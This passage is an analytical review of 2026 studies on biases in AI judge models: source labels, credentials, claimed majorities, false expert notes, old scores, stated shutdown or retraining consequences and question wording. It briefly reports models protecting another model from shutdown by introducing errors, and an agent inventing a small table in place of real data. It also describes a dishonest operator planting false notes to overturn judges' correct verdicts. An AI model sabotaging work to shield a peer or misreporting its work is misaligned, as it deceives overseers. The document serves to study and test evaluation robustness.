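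When no source was given, average agreement with the statements was above 90% for nearly every pairing of judge and writer. Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop was 6.2 points, in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. The drop was concentrated in international politics, where agreement fell by 24.4 points in DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 in Grok 2, 4.5 in Mistral and 2.6 in o3-mini, though Mistral's drop was not significant. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements credited to a Chinese person than with unlabelled ones.

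In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning included the objection that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have rated whether the speaker ought to hold that view rather than the argument itself.

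*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports a similar dependence when models rate political arguments credited to named organisations. A fixed bonus for each source can't explain its results, so an operator can't measure a label's effect once and subtract it from every score. A mismatch between the argument and the source's usual position could explain the prominent cases, but the experiments did not separate that mismatch from the source's familiarity or credibility.

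Like Tapwal and colleagues' paraphrased summaries, Germani and Spitale's statements have no correct verdict, so a changed rating is not necessarily an error.

### Credentials in simulated decisions

Judges of hiring, loan and insurance cases also see information about sources, usually credentials. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields and swapped one detail in each. A third of the swaps concerned authority, such as whether a degree came from MIT or a state university. They gave 11 models both versions of a sample of the cases and counted how many decisions changed.

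On average, exchanging credentials changed 5.8% of decisions. That is barely above the noise. When Basu and Chakraborty altered only punctuation or a single synonym, about 5% of decisions changed anyway. The average hides large differences between fields, however:

- In finance, 22.6% of recommendations changed, with a 95% interval from 15.7% to 31.5%.
- In hiring, 10.9% changed.
- Content moderation (6.5%), insurance (5.5%), healthcare (3.8%), lending (3.6%) and criminal justice (2.8%) were all close to the noise level or below it.
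- Education and legal assessment came to 0.9% each, and customer service to zero.

The finance result is less damning than it looks. In the paper's example, a company has the same revenue and growth in both versions, but the "strong buy" rating comes from either JP Morgan's top analyst or a retail investor's blog. Basu and Chakraborty treat that difference as irrelevant. But the rating is itself an earlier verdict, and a reader who thinks bank analysts forecast better than bloggers has some reason to give the analyst's rating more weight.

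The near-zero results also need caution, because they describe these cases and prompts and don't show that whole fields are safe. Each model saw only ten pairs per field, so a few one-sided cases could hide an effect. When GPT-5.2 judged 50 pairs built from real US criminal records, changing the source of the risk assessment changed 14% of its decisions, compared with 2.8% for all models on the invented criminal cases. In education, credentials changed 12.2% of decisions when the models first extracted the facts into a form and a fixed rule then determined the outcome.

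### Claimed majorities and model names in late 2026

Most of the judges described so far are old, and the early catalogues of judge biases are even older. Koo and colleagues tested six biases in 2024, including the tendency to follow a claimed majority, and Ye and colleagues collected twelve in a 2025 benchmark called CALM. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests on two judge models from 2024, five from 2026, and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models are fast, cheap judges that return probabilities instead of text.

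The majority test added a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this ..." to 439 pairs of answers. The figure was 60, 70, 80 or 90%, and the sentence always favored the worse answer. A separate test replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, putting a strong current model's name on the worse answer and an old, weak model's name on the better one.

They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its excess is above 5 points.

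| Judge | Kind | Excess with a claimed majority (95% interval) | Biased by a claimed majority? | Excess with model names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model, 2026 | 1 (0 to 2) | No | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 3 (1 to 6) | No | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model, 2026 | 5 (4 to 7) | No | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 6 (4 to 9) | No | 2 |
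| Qwen3.8-27B | Language model, 2026 | 6 (3 to 9) | No | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Language model, 2024 | 3 (1 to 5) | No | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Language model, 2024 | 15 (11 to 18) | Yes | 10 |
| Solar Decide | Typed decision model | 3 (0 to 6) | No | 8 |
| Tev1 4B | Typed decision model | 4 (3 to 6) | No | 21 |
| D1 | Typed decision model | 7 (5 to 9) | No | 8 |
| Clef Flash | Typed decision model | 12 (9 to 15) | Yes | 7 |
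| Kev 4B | Typed decision model | 19 (16 to 22) | Yes | 15 |
| Jev 1.13 | Typed decision model | 20 (16 to 24) | Yes | 2 |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed decision model | 26 (22 to 30) | Yes | 4 |
| Clef | Typed decision model | 27 (23 to 31) | Yes | 5 |

None of the five 2026 language models meets the criterion for bias, but five of the eight typed decision models do. A model marked "No" in the table may still be affected. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B could each be changing as many as 9 verdicts in 100, and three of the five 2026 language models would count as biased if the threshold were 2 points instead of 5.

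Model names bias three of the typed decision models but none of the 2026 language models. The prompt told every judge not to favour certain names but did not mention majorities, so the test using model names and the test using claims about majority opinion aren't equally hard.

Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen has an excess of 6 points under a claimed majority, while the two models built on it have 26 and 27. Something in the conversion makes them more suggestible, possibly the extra training, the form of the request or the missing written explanation. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes.

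Claims of larger majorities had more influence. Across the typed decision models, the median share of verdicts that stayed the same fell from 87% with a claimed 60% majority to 80% with a claimed 90% majority. These claims were invented and always favored the wrong answer. A real poll, however, might be good evidence of which answer people find more helpful, and Bayes' rule requires giving a larger majority more weight.

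A hint can also shift a typed decision model's probabilities without changing its verdict. For the median model, the claim raised the probability of the favoured answer by 0.10. If an operator used that probability as a training reward, the hint would influence the trained model even if every verdict stayed the same.

Lukassen and colleagues did not test the labels "human" or "AI", which greatly shifted the verdicts of Haverals and Martin's models. The good results that Lukassen and colleagues report for the newest language models may therefore not hold for those labels.

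### A citation inside the answer

CALM tests the effect of authority by adding an invented book, web address or quotation to one of the answers. In the notation used earlier, this changes the item x, while a claimed majority changes the context C. The invented citation is therefore part of the work being judged, not an operator's hint. An operator would be giving a hint by writing "The second answer cites a peer-reviewed source" beneath two unaltered answers.

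CALM reported that judges favored answers with citations. In the October 2026 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo still did, choosing the worse answer 12 percentage points more often when it had an invented citation. Every other judge chose an answer less often when it had the citation. For the median 2026 language model, the share of verdicts for the better answer rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 31% when it was on the better one.

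That fall may partly reflect sound judgement rather than failure. The people who built the datasets decided which answer was better before anyone added a citation. Adding a fabricated source makes an answer worse, perhaps worse than its rival. If the heater company's chatbot supported correct advice with a safety manual that doesn't exist, a careful reviewer would mark the answer down and start to doubt the rest of it.

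Some of the invented citations were easy to suspect. One supported an answer to a school biology question with a remark about a bird leaving its nest, credited to Nelson Mandela. Invented quotations changed more verdicts than invented books or web addresses did. However, the judges could not look anything up, and they may dislike any citation in a short answer. Lukassen and colleagues say that a test with real citations would be needed to tell whether the judges distrust fabricated citations or citations in general.

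## Notes that state an earlier verdict or score

Unlike a source label, a note about an earlier verdict or score gives the judge someone else's conclusion. Two 2026 experiments measured how strongly such notes influence judge models, one with judges that could inspect the work with tools and the other with judges that could only read it.

### A false expert note and four tool-using judges

Brown and colleagues tested whether a judge that gathers its own evidence still relies on it when told in a note that an expert disagrees. The judges were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge read the log of an AI agent's attempt at a task, inspected the result with tools, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The correct verdicts came from each dataset's automatic checks.

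Three of the five datasets came from AJ-Bench, a benchmark for tool-using judges, and covered database changes, file organisation and web research. The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which covers repairs to real software. Each judge was given about 980 items across the five datasets.

Each verdict was the majority of three runs, first without a note and then with one added to the system prompt. The note stated a domain expert's confident contrary verdict but gave no evidence. The table shows the harmful flip rate, the number of initially correct verdicts, and how many of them were overturned.

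| Judge | Database | Files | Web research | Terminal | Software repair | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 48% (29/61) | 40% (43/107) | 36% (41/113) | 39% (28/71) | 37% (146/395) | 38% (287/747) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% (22/46) | 29% (25/86) | 6% (7/109) | 14% (13/93) | 36% (129/357) | 28% (196/691) |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% (36/47) | 57% (43/76) | 14% (15/107) | 33% (28/85) | 12% (47/392) | 24% (169/707) |
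| Sonnet 4.6 | 26% (15/57) | 10% (10/97) | 27% (30/110) | 18% (13/74) | 3% (10/393) | 11% (78/731) |

The paper's headline claim is that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. That figure matches Opus 4.7's average over the five datasets, but several individual results are higher. The highest, 77%, is based on only 47 verdicts and has a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 86%.

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76.3%. If a dishonest operator knew which verdicts it had got right and added a false note to all of those and only those, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges. Under the same attack, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%.

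When every item carried a contrary note, some of the notes were right, and the judges corrected some of their mistakes. Opus 4.7 still dropped to 62.3%, but Sonnet 4.6 ended at 75.1% because 81 helpful flips offset 78 harmful ones. Brown and colleagues treat this as the case of a stray note that might point either way. However, a real stray note often agrees with the judge. Suppose notes are right with probability p, whether or not the judge is right, and suppose notes that agree with the judge change nothing. Notes then raise accuracy if

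p > harmful flips / (harmful flips + helpful flips).

The threshold is 66% for Opus 4.7, 62% for GPT-OSS-120B, 57% for Qwen3-235B and 49% for Sonnet 4.6. An operator whose earlier verdicts are usually right might therefore gain from including them, even if the judge tends to defer to them. The gain would be smaller in practice, because an earlier reviewer and a judge tend to get the same hard items wrong.

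### The migration of 200 rows

In the paper's main example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database table. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their IDs, confirmed that the required fields were blank and compared individual records with the originals. It passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The second judge was told that an expert had verified that the agent "DEFINITELY" did not succeed, stronger wording than in the main experiment. It ran much the same checks and called the database evidence clear. It then made three more checks to try to reconcile this evidence with the expert's claim, and again found nothing wrong. In its final explanation, it conceded that the evidence strongly indicated success, but wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It failed the run with a confidence of 0.7 and listed the expert's claim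 among its evidence, while noting that the claim contradicted the database.

Taken literally, these confidence figures mean that the odds of success fell from 99:1 to 3:7. Under Bayes' rule, an expert's verdict could justify that drop only if the expert were right about 99.6% of the time, and the judge knew nothing about this expert's record.

### Verdicts that would have changed anyway

Brown and colleagues don't report how often a judge's majority verdict changes when they run the judge three more times without a note. The harmful flip rate therefore includes an unknown number of changes that happened by chance.

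Other experiments show roughly how often verdicts change on repetition alone, although they tested judges that compare two answers without using tools. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 comparisons, at the setting that should minimise random variation. The verdict differed between runs on 6.4% of items on average. Two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed about 14% of their verdicts when runs were repeated. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the rate ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on how the researchers set up the judge. In the same study, repetition alone could account for three quarters to four fifths of the verdicts that changed under two sets of reworded instructions.

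Taking the majority of three runs removes only part of this noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, all the disagreement came from a fifth of the items, where two runs disagreed about 32% of the time. A judge would disagree with itself at that rate if it picked one verdict in 80% of its runs on these items and another in 20%. If that judge's verdict were instead decided by the majority of three runs, repeating the process would still give a different verdict 19% of the time on these items, or on about 4% of all items. Three of the four judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment also ran at a setting that allows more random variation.

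Noise of this size could explain all of Sonnet 4.6's 3% on software repairs and GPT-OSS-120B's 6% on web research, but it can't explain the 38% for Opus 4.7.

It also casts doubt on the finding about the weak note, which came from a reviewer who had "only skimmed" the work. That note overturned an average of 11% of right verdicts across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, or 8% when all right verdicts are pooled. Brown and colleagues stress that the rate was above zero for every judge and dataset, but chance alone could produce that result. The comparison with the expert note is more reliable, because chance should affect both conditions about equally. The expert note overturned 26% of the pooled right verdicts, more than three times as many as the weak note.

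### Which notes persuade a judge

To compare different wordings of the note, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a set of failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible kinds of error. The judge marked each kind as present or absent. The note named every kind on the list, and the score is the percentage of previously unmarked errors that the judge marked as present when given the note.

| Feature of the note | Share of unmarked errors that the judge added |
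|---|---|
| Assertion or request to check | States that the errors are present: 65%. Tells the judge to treat the run as having them: 46%. Asks the judge to verify them: 22% to 24% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Earlier judge model: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appearing to": 35%. "Possibly": 22% |
| Position | System prompt: 77%. Final user message: 66%. One message at the end of the agent's log: 43%. Five messages within the log: 34%. Twenty-five messages: 42% |

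Notes that said the errors were present had about three times the effect of notes that asked the judge to check for them. The requests also said that an expert had "flagged" the errors, which is a weaker claim than saying they exist, so the difference may partly come from how certain the wording was. A note that named a source but made no claim had no more effect than a placebo of the same length. Attributing the claim to a machine made it less persuasive than giving no source, and repeating it throughout the log did not increase its effect.

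The researchers had no answer key for the kinds of error, and some of the added marks may be right, so these percentages are not error rates. They also come from only one judge, but the one whose pass-or-fail verdicts changed least. A judge can keep its overall verdict and still accept most of a note's specific accusations.

Across the four judges, false notes of failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes of success. On database tasks, a false note of failure overturned 61% of correct passes, while a false note of success overturned 34% of correct fails. The difference was in the same direction for files (50% and 18%), web research (53% and 14%) and terminal tasks (28% and 5%), but was reversed for software repairs (21% and 36%). Brown and colleagues suggest that when the agent's log shows passing tests, a note of failure is less likely to change a judge's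 approval of a repair. They also suspect that the judges saw parts of the well-known software repair benchmark in training.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found some evidence that the source's rank has an effect. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a line such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B". They varied the endorser's rank over four levels and whether the endorsed answer was right. The models were answering questions, not judging someone else's work. The table shows, in percentage points, how endorsements changed the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. Its accuracy without an endorsement was 54.3%.

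| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Most of the harm from wrong endorsements appears only at the top rank, although Mammen and colleagues describe a steady gradient. Gemma-2-9B follows the same pattern on these questions, losing 3.8 points when a resident endorses a wrong answer and 22.5 when a physician does. Some results don't fit a gradient. A wrong endorsement from a first-year student raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 18.1 points, and a right one lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 12.7. The models may treat a junior person's endorsement as a reason to avoid an answer, or the extra line may have affected their answers whatever it said. The experiment had no placebo line to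 separate these explanations.

The researchers also read each answer directly from the model's probabilities, without letting it reason first. Several models scored close to chance without an endorsement, so they had little knowledge for the endorser to override. The experiment supports the claim that a top credential makes an endorsement more influential, but it provides little evidence about models that reason before answering.

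### Three routes to a wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three categories by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. In over-trust, the judge finds the right answer but then defers to the note, as in the database example. In fabrication, the judge invents a fact or requirement. In under-investigation, it stops before making the decisive check.

In one case of fabrication, an agent had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that every file was in the right place but failed the run because the agent had supposedly worked in a backup directory instead of the real one. The judge's own command had shown that the directory the agent used was the one under evaluation.

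In one task, the judge investigated too little when it was given a note that the work was complete. The task required an analysis of about 240,000 current salaries, but the agent had invented a table with 12 rows and analysed that instead. Without the note, the judge made 30 tool calls, queried the real tables and rated the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the note, it stopped after 11 tool calls and rated the work 95.

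A note can also prompt a useful check. One agent misreported a film director's list of favourite films, and the website blocked the judge from reading the original page. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible. With a note that the agent had failed, it found an archived copy of the page and discovered the mistake.

Three language models classified the harmful flips by majority vote. They attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's flips and 75% of Opus's to over-trust, while the two open models' failures were spread more widely across the three categories. The paper lists Opus 4.7 in its set-up, but refers to Opus 4.6 in the introduction, where it reports the 75%, and in the appendix on the classified sample. This may be a slip, but the 75% can't safely be combined with the flip rates for Opus 4.7.

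Three people independently classified the 97 harmful flips about task success. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% fabrication. They agreed with the models on 74% of cases. The appendix also mentions 59 human-labelled cases of over-trust, which doesn't match 73% of 97 (about 71). Over-trust is the most common type by either count.

The models labelled 26 of the 97 flips as fabrication, far more than the people did. This weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that judges fabricate more on checkable questions. Brown and colleagues infer this from the models' labels, in which fabrication was at 33% for task success and 11% to 19% for two open-ended qualities. The human figure for task success was 9%, which removes the evidence for that difference, though nobody checked the labels for the open-ended qualities.

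The paper also reports that the Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23, while the open models flipped less often in such runs. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a Claude judge to look harder would not solve the problem. But the judges chose how long to investigate. Hard items probably need more turns and are easier to flip, and a judge trying to reconcile its findings with a false note also takes longer. To show the effect of investigating more, an experiment would have to control how much the judges investigate.

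Because the note was so explicit, the experiment is a good test of whether deference occurs but a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary pipelines, where a more typical hint is an old score in a metadata field.

### Old scores on twenty texts

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight judge models score 20 texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to be competent but not exceptional. Each judge saw every text in three versions, one with no metadata, one with a tag calling it a revision, and one with the full metadata block, including a random failing score. The researchers called each judge 100 times on each version at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

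The table compares the full block with no metadata. A text passes if it scores at least 4 out of 5.

| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
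| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges lowered their scores, two of them only very slightly. The increases in pass rate for the last two judges are within the margin of error. Scores also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and text with an initial average between 3 and 4.5, so the drop was not limited to texts that started near the top of the scale. The random setting made little difference.

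Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how an old score affects the new score GPT-4.1 gives to one creative-writing text. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision tag and 4.36 with an old score. The probability that the new score would begin with a 4 rose from 7% to nearly 100%, and it barely depended on whether the old score was 1 or 3.9. The judge seems to have reacted to the presence of a failing score, but it may have reacted to the rest of the metadata block, since the experiment had no version with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

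This result doesn't hold for every text. The size of the old score clearly mattered for a summary that the researchers used in a separate test, where GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the old score. The experiments also don't show whether a high old score would raise the new one, because every old score was a failing one.

### Wrong labels in a company's compliance system

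The same researchers tested categorical verdicts on 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 222 of the items wrong, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to review those 222.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an older classifier's errors when it did not see the classifier's label, and 11.3% when it did. With a tag that only marked the item as a revision, it corrected 23.0%, so the wrong label probably caused the drop, rather than the idea of a second review. Even without the label, GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's exact mistake 66% of the time, which shows how hard these items were.

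The researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the 219 items that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these items fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of its 167 initially correct verdicts, 17 (10.2%, 95% interval 5.9% to 15.1%) changed to the wrong label it had been shown.

The tests show that one stage's mistakes can remain after a second review. They don't measure how passing on all the old labels would affect overall accuracy, because every label in the tests was wrong, whereas about half of the classifier's real labels were right.

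### Why judges and tasks differ

A judge's size and accuracy don't reliably predict how far a note will shift its verdicts or scores. The smallest Llama model shifted its scores more than the two larger ones did, and Opus 4.7 deferred to the note far more than the slightly less accurate Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the work in the terminal and software datasets, and favouring its own work may have helped it resist the note there. But it also resisted the note better than Opus 4.7 on the other three datasets.

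Some judges may look steady because their scores hardly vary. In a follow-up by Kapetanovic and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B began its score with a 4 almost every time, whether or not it was shown an earlier score. A judge that gives nearly every text a 4 will not follow a hint, but it will also detect few differences in quality.

How much a drop in scores changes the pass rate also depends on how many texts had scored just above the pass mark. Gemma 2 9B lowered its scores by only 0.07 points, but its pass rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its scores almost four times as much, and its pass rate fell by only 4.4 percentage points.

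Evidence can contradict a note more decisively in some tasks than in others. The average effect of an old score was −0.05 points for code review and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three kinds of text. Brown and colleagues similarly suggest that false notes affect judges less on software repairs because a judge can run tests. Their table only partly supports this. Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B had their lowest flip rates on software repairs, but Opus 4.7 flipped almost as often as on other tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B flipped more often than on three of the other four.

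Hints can also shift verdicts on code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws, and told them that an earlier analysis had found the code either safe or vulnerable. Susceptibility, measured by how far correct and false alarms differed between the two notes, averaged 23.5%. Verdicts on flaws that a model must reason about were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as verdicts on flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. The models often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw. The notes mostly changed how often the models raised an alarm, and did not improve their ability to tell safe code from vulnerable code.

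Judges can also give a supplied score less weight than the operator wants. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three models grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. The prompt gave a score from another model and told the judge to depart from it only on substantial evidence. When the researchers tried all four possible scores on each paper, the judge's final score matched the supplied one 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if the judge had ignored it. Supplying the score that human experts had given nevertheless raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points. Most of the papers deserved scores near 3, so the judges probably moved readily between neighbouring scores but did not follow an implausible one.

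## Stated consequences, question wording and pressure after the verdict

A note about an earlier verdict at least gives the judge someone's opinion of the item. An operator can also influence a judge without offering any evidence, by mentioning what will happen to the system under test, reversing the question, or asking whether the judge is sure.

### A shutdown, retraining or a wider release

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested stated consequences on three open models acting as judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each judge marked the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for 18,240 verdicts in all. One prompt mentioned no consequence. The other three each stated one: that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring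 models would be released to millions of users.

The prompts came from two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of everyday questions. Each prompt had a safe and helpful response, a refusal, an overtly harmful response and a deliberately ambiguous borderline response. One borderline response explains which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the warnings.

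The table averages the detailed results over the three judges and three consequences. A negative shift means fewer "unsafe" verdicts.

| Response | Marked unsafe with no stated consequence (range) | Verdict shift, HarmBench | Verdict shift, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1% to 14% | −2.0 points | +0.2 points |
| Borderline | 33% to 43% | −5.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Refusal | 0% to 2% | −0.6 points | 0.0 points |
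| Overtly harmful | 69% to 96% | −2.2 points | −0.8 points |

DeepSeek-R1 had the largest shift on the two safety benchmarks. It flagged 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench responses when the prompt stated no consequence and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned a wider release. All three judges became more lenient on these responses under all three consequences.

Leniency means fewer false alarms on safe responses, and borderline responses have no agreed verdict to judge it against. It is plainly harmful only on overtly harmful responses, where the average shift was about 2 points or less.

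Gupta and colleagues argue that the pattern is too consistent to be chance. They count 58 of 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence as lenient. A binomial test, which treats each combination as a separate coin toss, gives a probability below 0.001. Their count includes combinations with no change. Their detailed results show 46 lenient shifts, 16 strict shifts and 10 combinations with no change. Six of those 10 are for refusals that Qwen did not mark unsafe under any prompt, so Qwen could not have become more lenient on them.

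The 72 combinations are also not independent. Each baseline is shared by three of them, so one unusually strict baseline run would make all three consequences look lenient. Averaging the three leaves 22 non-zero results, of which 17 are lenient, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance rises to about 0.008. All three judges also saw the same responses, and averaging over the judges as well leaves eight sets of responses, six of them lenient. At least six would be lenient by chance about one time in seven. This last test is conservative because it ignores the size of the shifts, but it shows how much of the certainty came from counting related results separately.

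Most of the effect comes from HarmBench, which has 30 lenient shifts and 3 strict ones, compared with 16 and 13 for WildGuard. The paper's summary gives average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each pairing of judge and consequence across both benchmarks, but averages calculated from its detailed results range from −0.3 to −2.6.

Chance could explain many of the individual shifts, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. If an identical rerun changed 10% of the verdicts on 150 responses, equally often in each direction, the net shift would have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Chance could then easily produce a shift of 3 or 4 points, but would be unlikely to produce one of 9.8. Overall scores vary less between runs when the sample is larger. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, rerunning the default set-up moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, although a fifth of the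 individual outcomes changed.

It is also unclear what the judges were reacting to. Retraining had the largest average effect (−2.2 points), followed by permanent shutdown (−1.3) and release to millions of people (−1.2). If the judges were protecting the model under test, shutdown should have moved them more than retraining, and release should have made them stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any high-stakes context makes judges avoid conflict. But each of these prompts also called its contents important, and two mentioned safety monitoring or a safety audit. Gupta and colleagues did not test a prompt with the same emphasis but no stated consequence. Extra text alone may not be enough to shift verdicts, since Alloula and colleagues found that irrelevant context barely changed the performance of most safety judges.

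The prompts did not define "unsafe" either. Qwen marked 77% of the refusals to everyday MT-Bench questions as unsafe, presumably because the refusals were unhelpful. When the prompt stated a consequence, the share that Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 marked unsafe rose by up to 11 percentage points. The 72 combinations do not include MT-Bench.

Testing a prompt sentence by sentence can show which part of it shifts the verdicts. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, found that a short "strict grader" preamble left 14 of 17 open models with an average error of at least 8 points on a 35-point exam. They traced the damage to two sentences about withholding credit and found that the stern tone was not responsible. Those sentences change the marking standard, so they are part of the rubric rather than hints. The same method could still separate the effect of a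 stated consequence from the effect of the emphasis around it.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer judges. An effect on them is plausible, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that eight newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by introducing errors into their work. But those models knew about past interactions with the other model, and that study did not measure how a sentence about consequences shifts a judge's verdicts.

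### The same question asked both ways

An operator who wants to know whether a chatbot gave harmful help can ask a judge either whether the response provided it or whether the response avoided providing it. A consistent judge that answers "yes" to one question should answer "no" to the other. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put such pairs of questions to 14 judge models in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. They used 1,000 items each for truthfulness, toxicity and grammar, and 300 for harmful help. For some of the judges, the table gives the percentage of items on which each one's two answers were contradictory.

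| Judge | Truthfulness | Harmful help | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
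| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

If an item has a correct answer, exactly one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.7% of harmful-help items, so its error rate on them, averaged over the two wordings, was at least 5.3%. Any items it got wrong under both wordings would raise that rate.

Small models contradicted themselves most, but size does not reliably predict how often a model will do this. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items but only 4% of the grammar items. The Llama models leaned slightly towards "yes" and OpenAI's models slightly towards "no", while the Qwen models varied. Rewording a question can therefore shift different judges' verdicts in different directions.

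Hwang and colleagues did not ask the same question twice, so their rates include some chance changes. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, reports that GPT-5 changed 4.6% of its verdicts when it received identical prompts, though mostly on items chosen to be difficult. Wording may therefore explain only part of the best judges' contradictions. The two questions about harmful help also may not be exact opposites. A reply that misses the point of a dangerous request provides no harmful help, but a judge might hesitate to say it avoids harm.

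Both wordings leave both answers open, so they are a weaker cue than a leading question.

### Who is "Me" in the transcript

The way an operator displays a conversation can also favour one side. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", changing nothing else. Four models then judged whether an attack had occurred, who had made it, and whose behaviour was more problematic.

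With the full conversation visible, the models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time when everyone had a username. The figure fell to 58.5% when the attacker was labeled "Me" and rose to 70.5% when someone else was labeled "Me". This 12-point gap grew to 16.5 points when the researchers removed the attack from the transcript. The label changed how often the models detected an attack by only about 1 point.

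The rise to 70.5% probably doesn't reflect better judgement, because in a conversation between two people, a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only blame the attacker. When the models had to name the attacker, the gain over usernames was 13.1 points with two speakers and disappeared with six.

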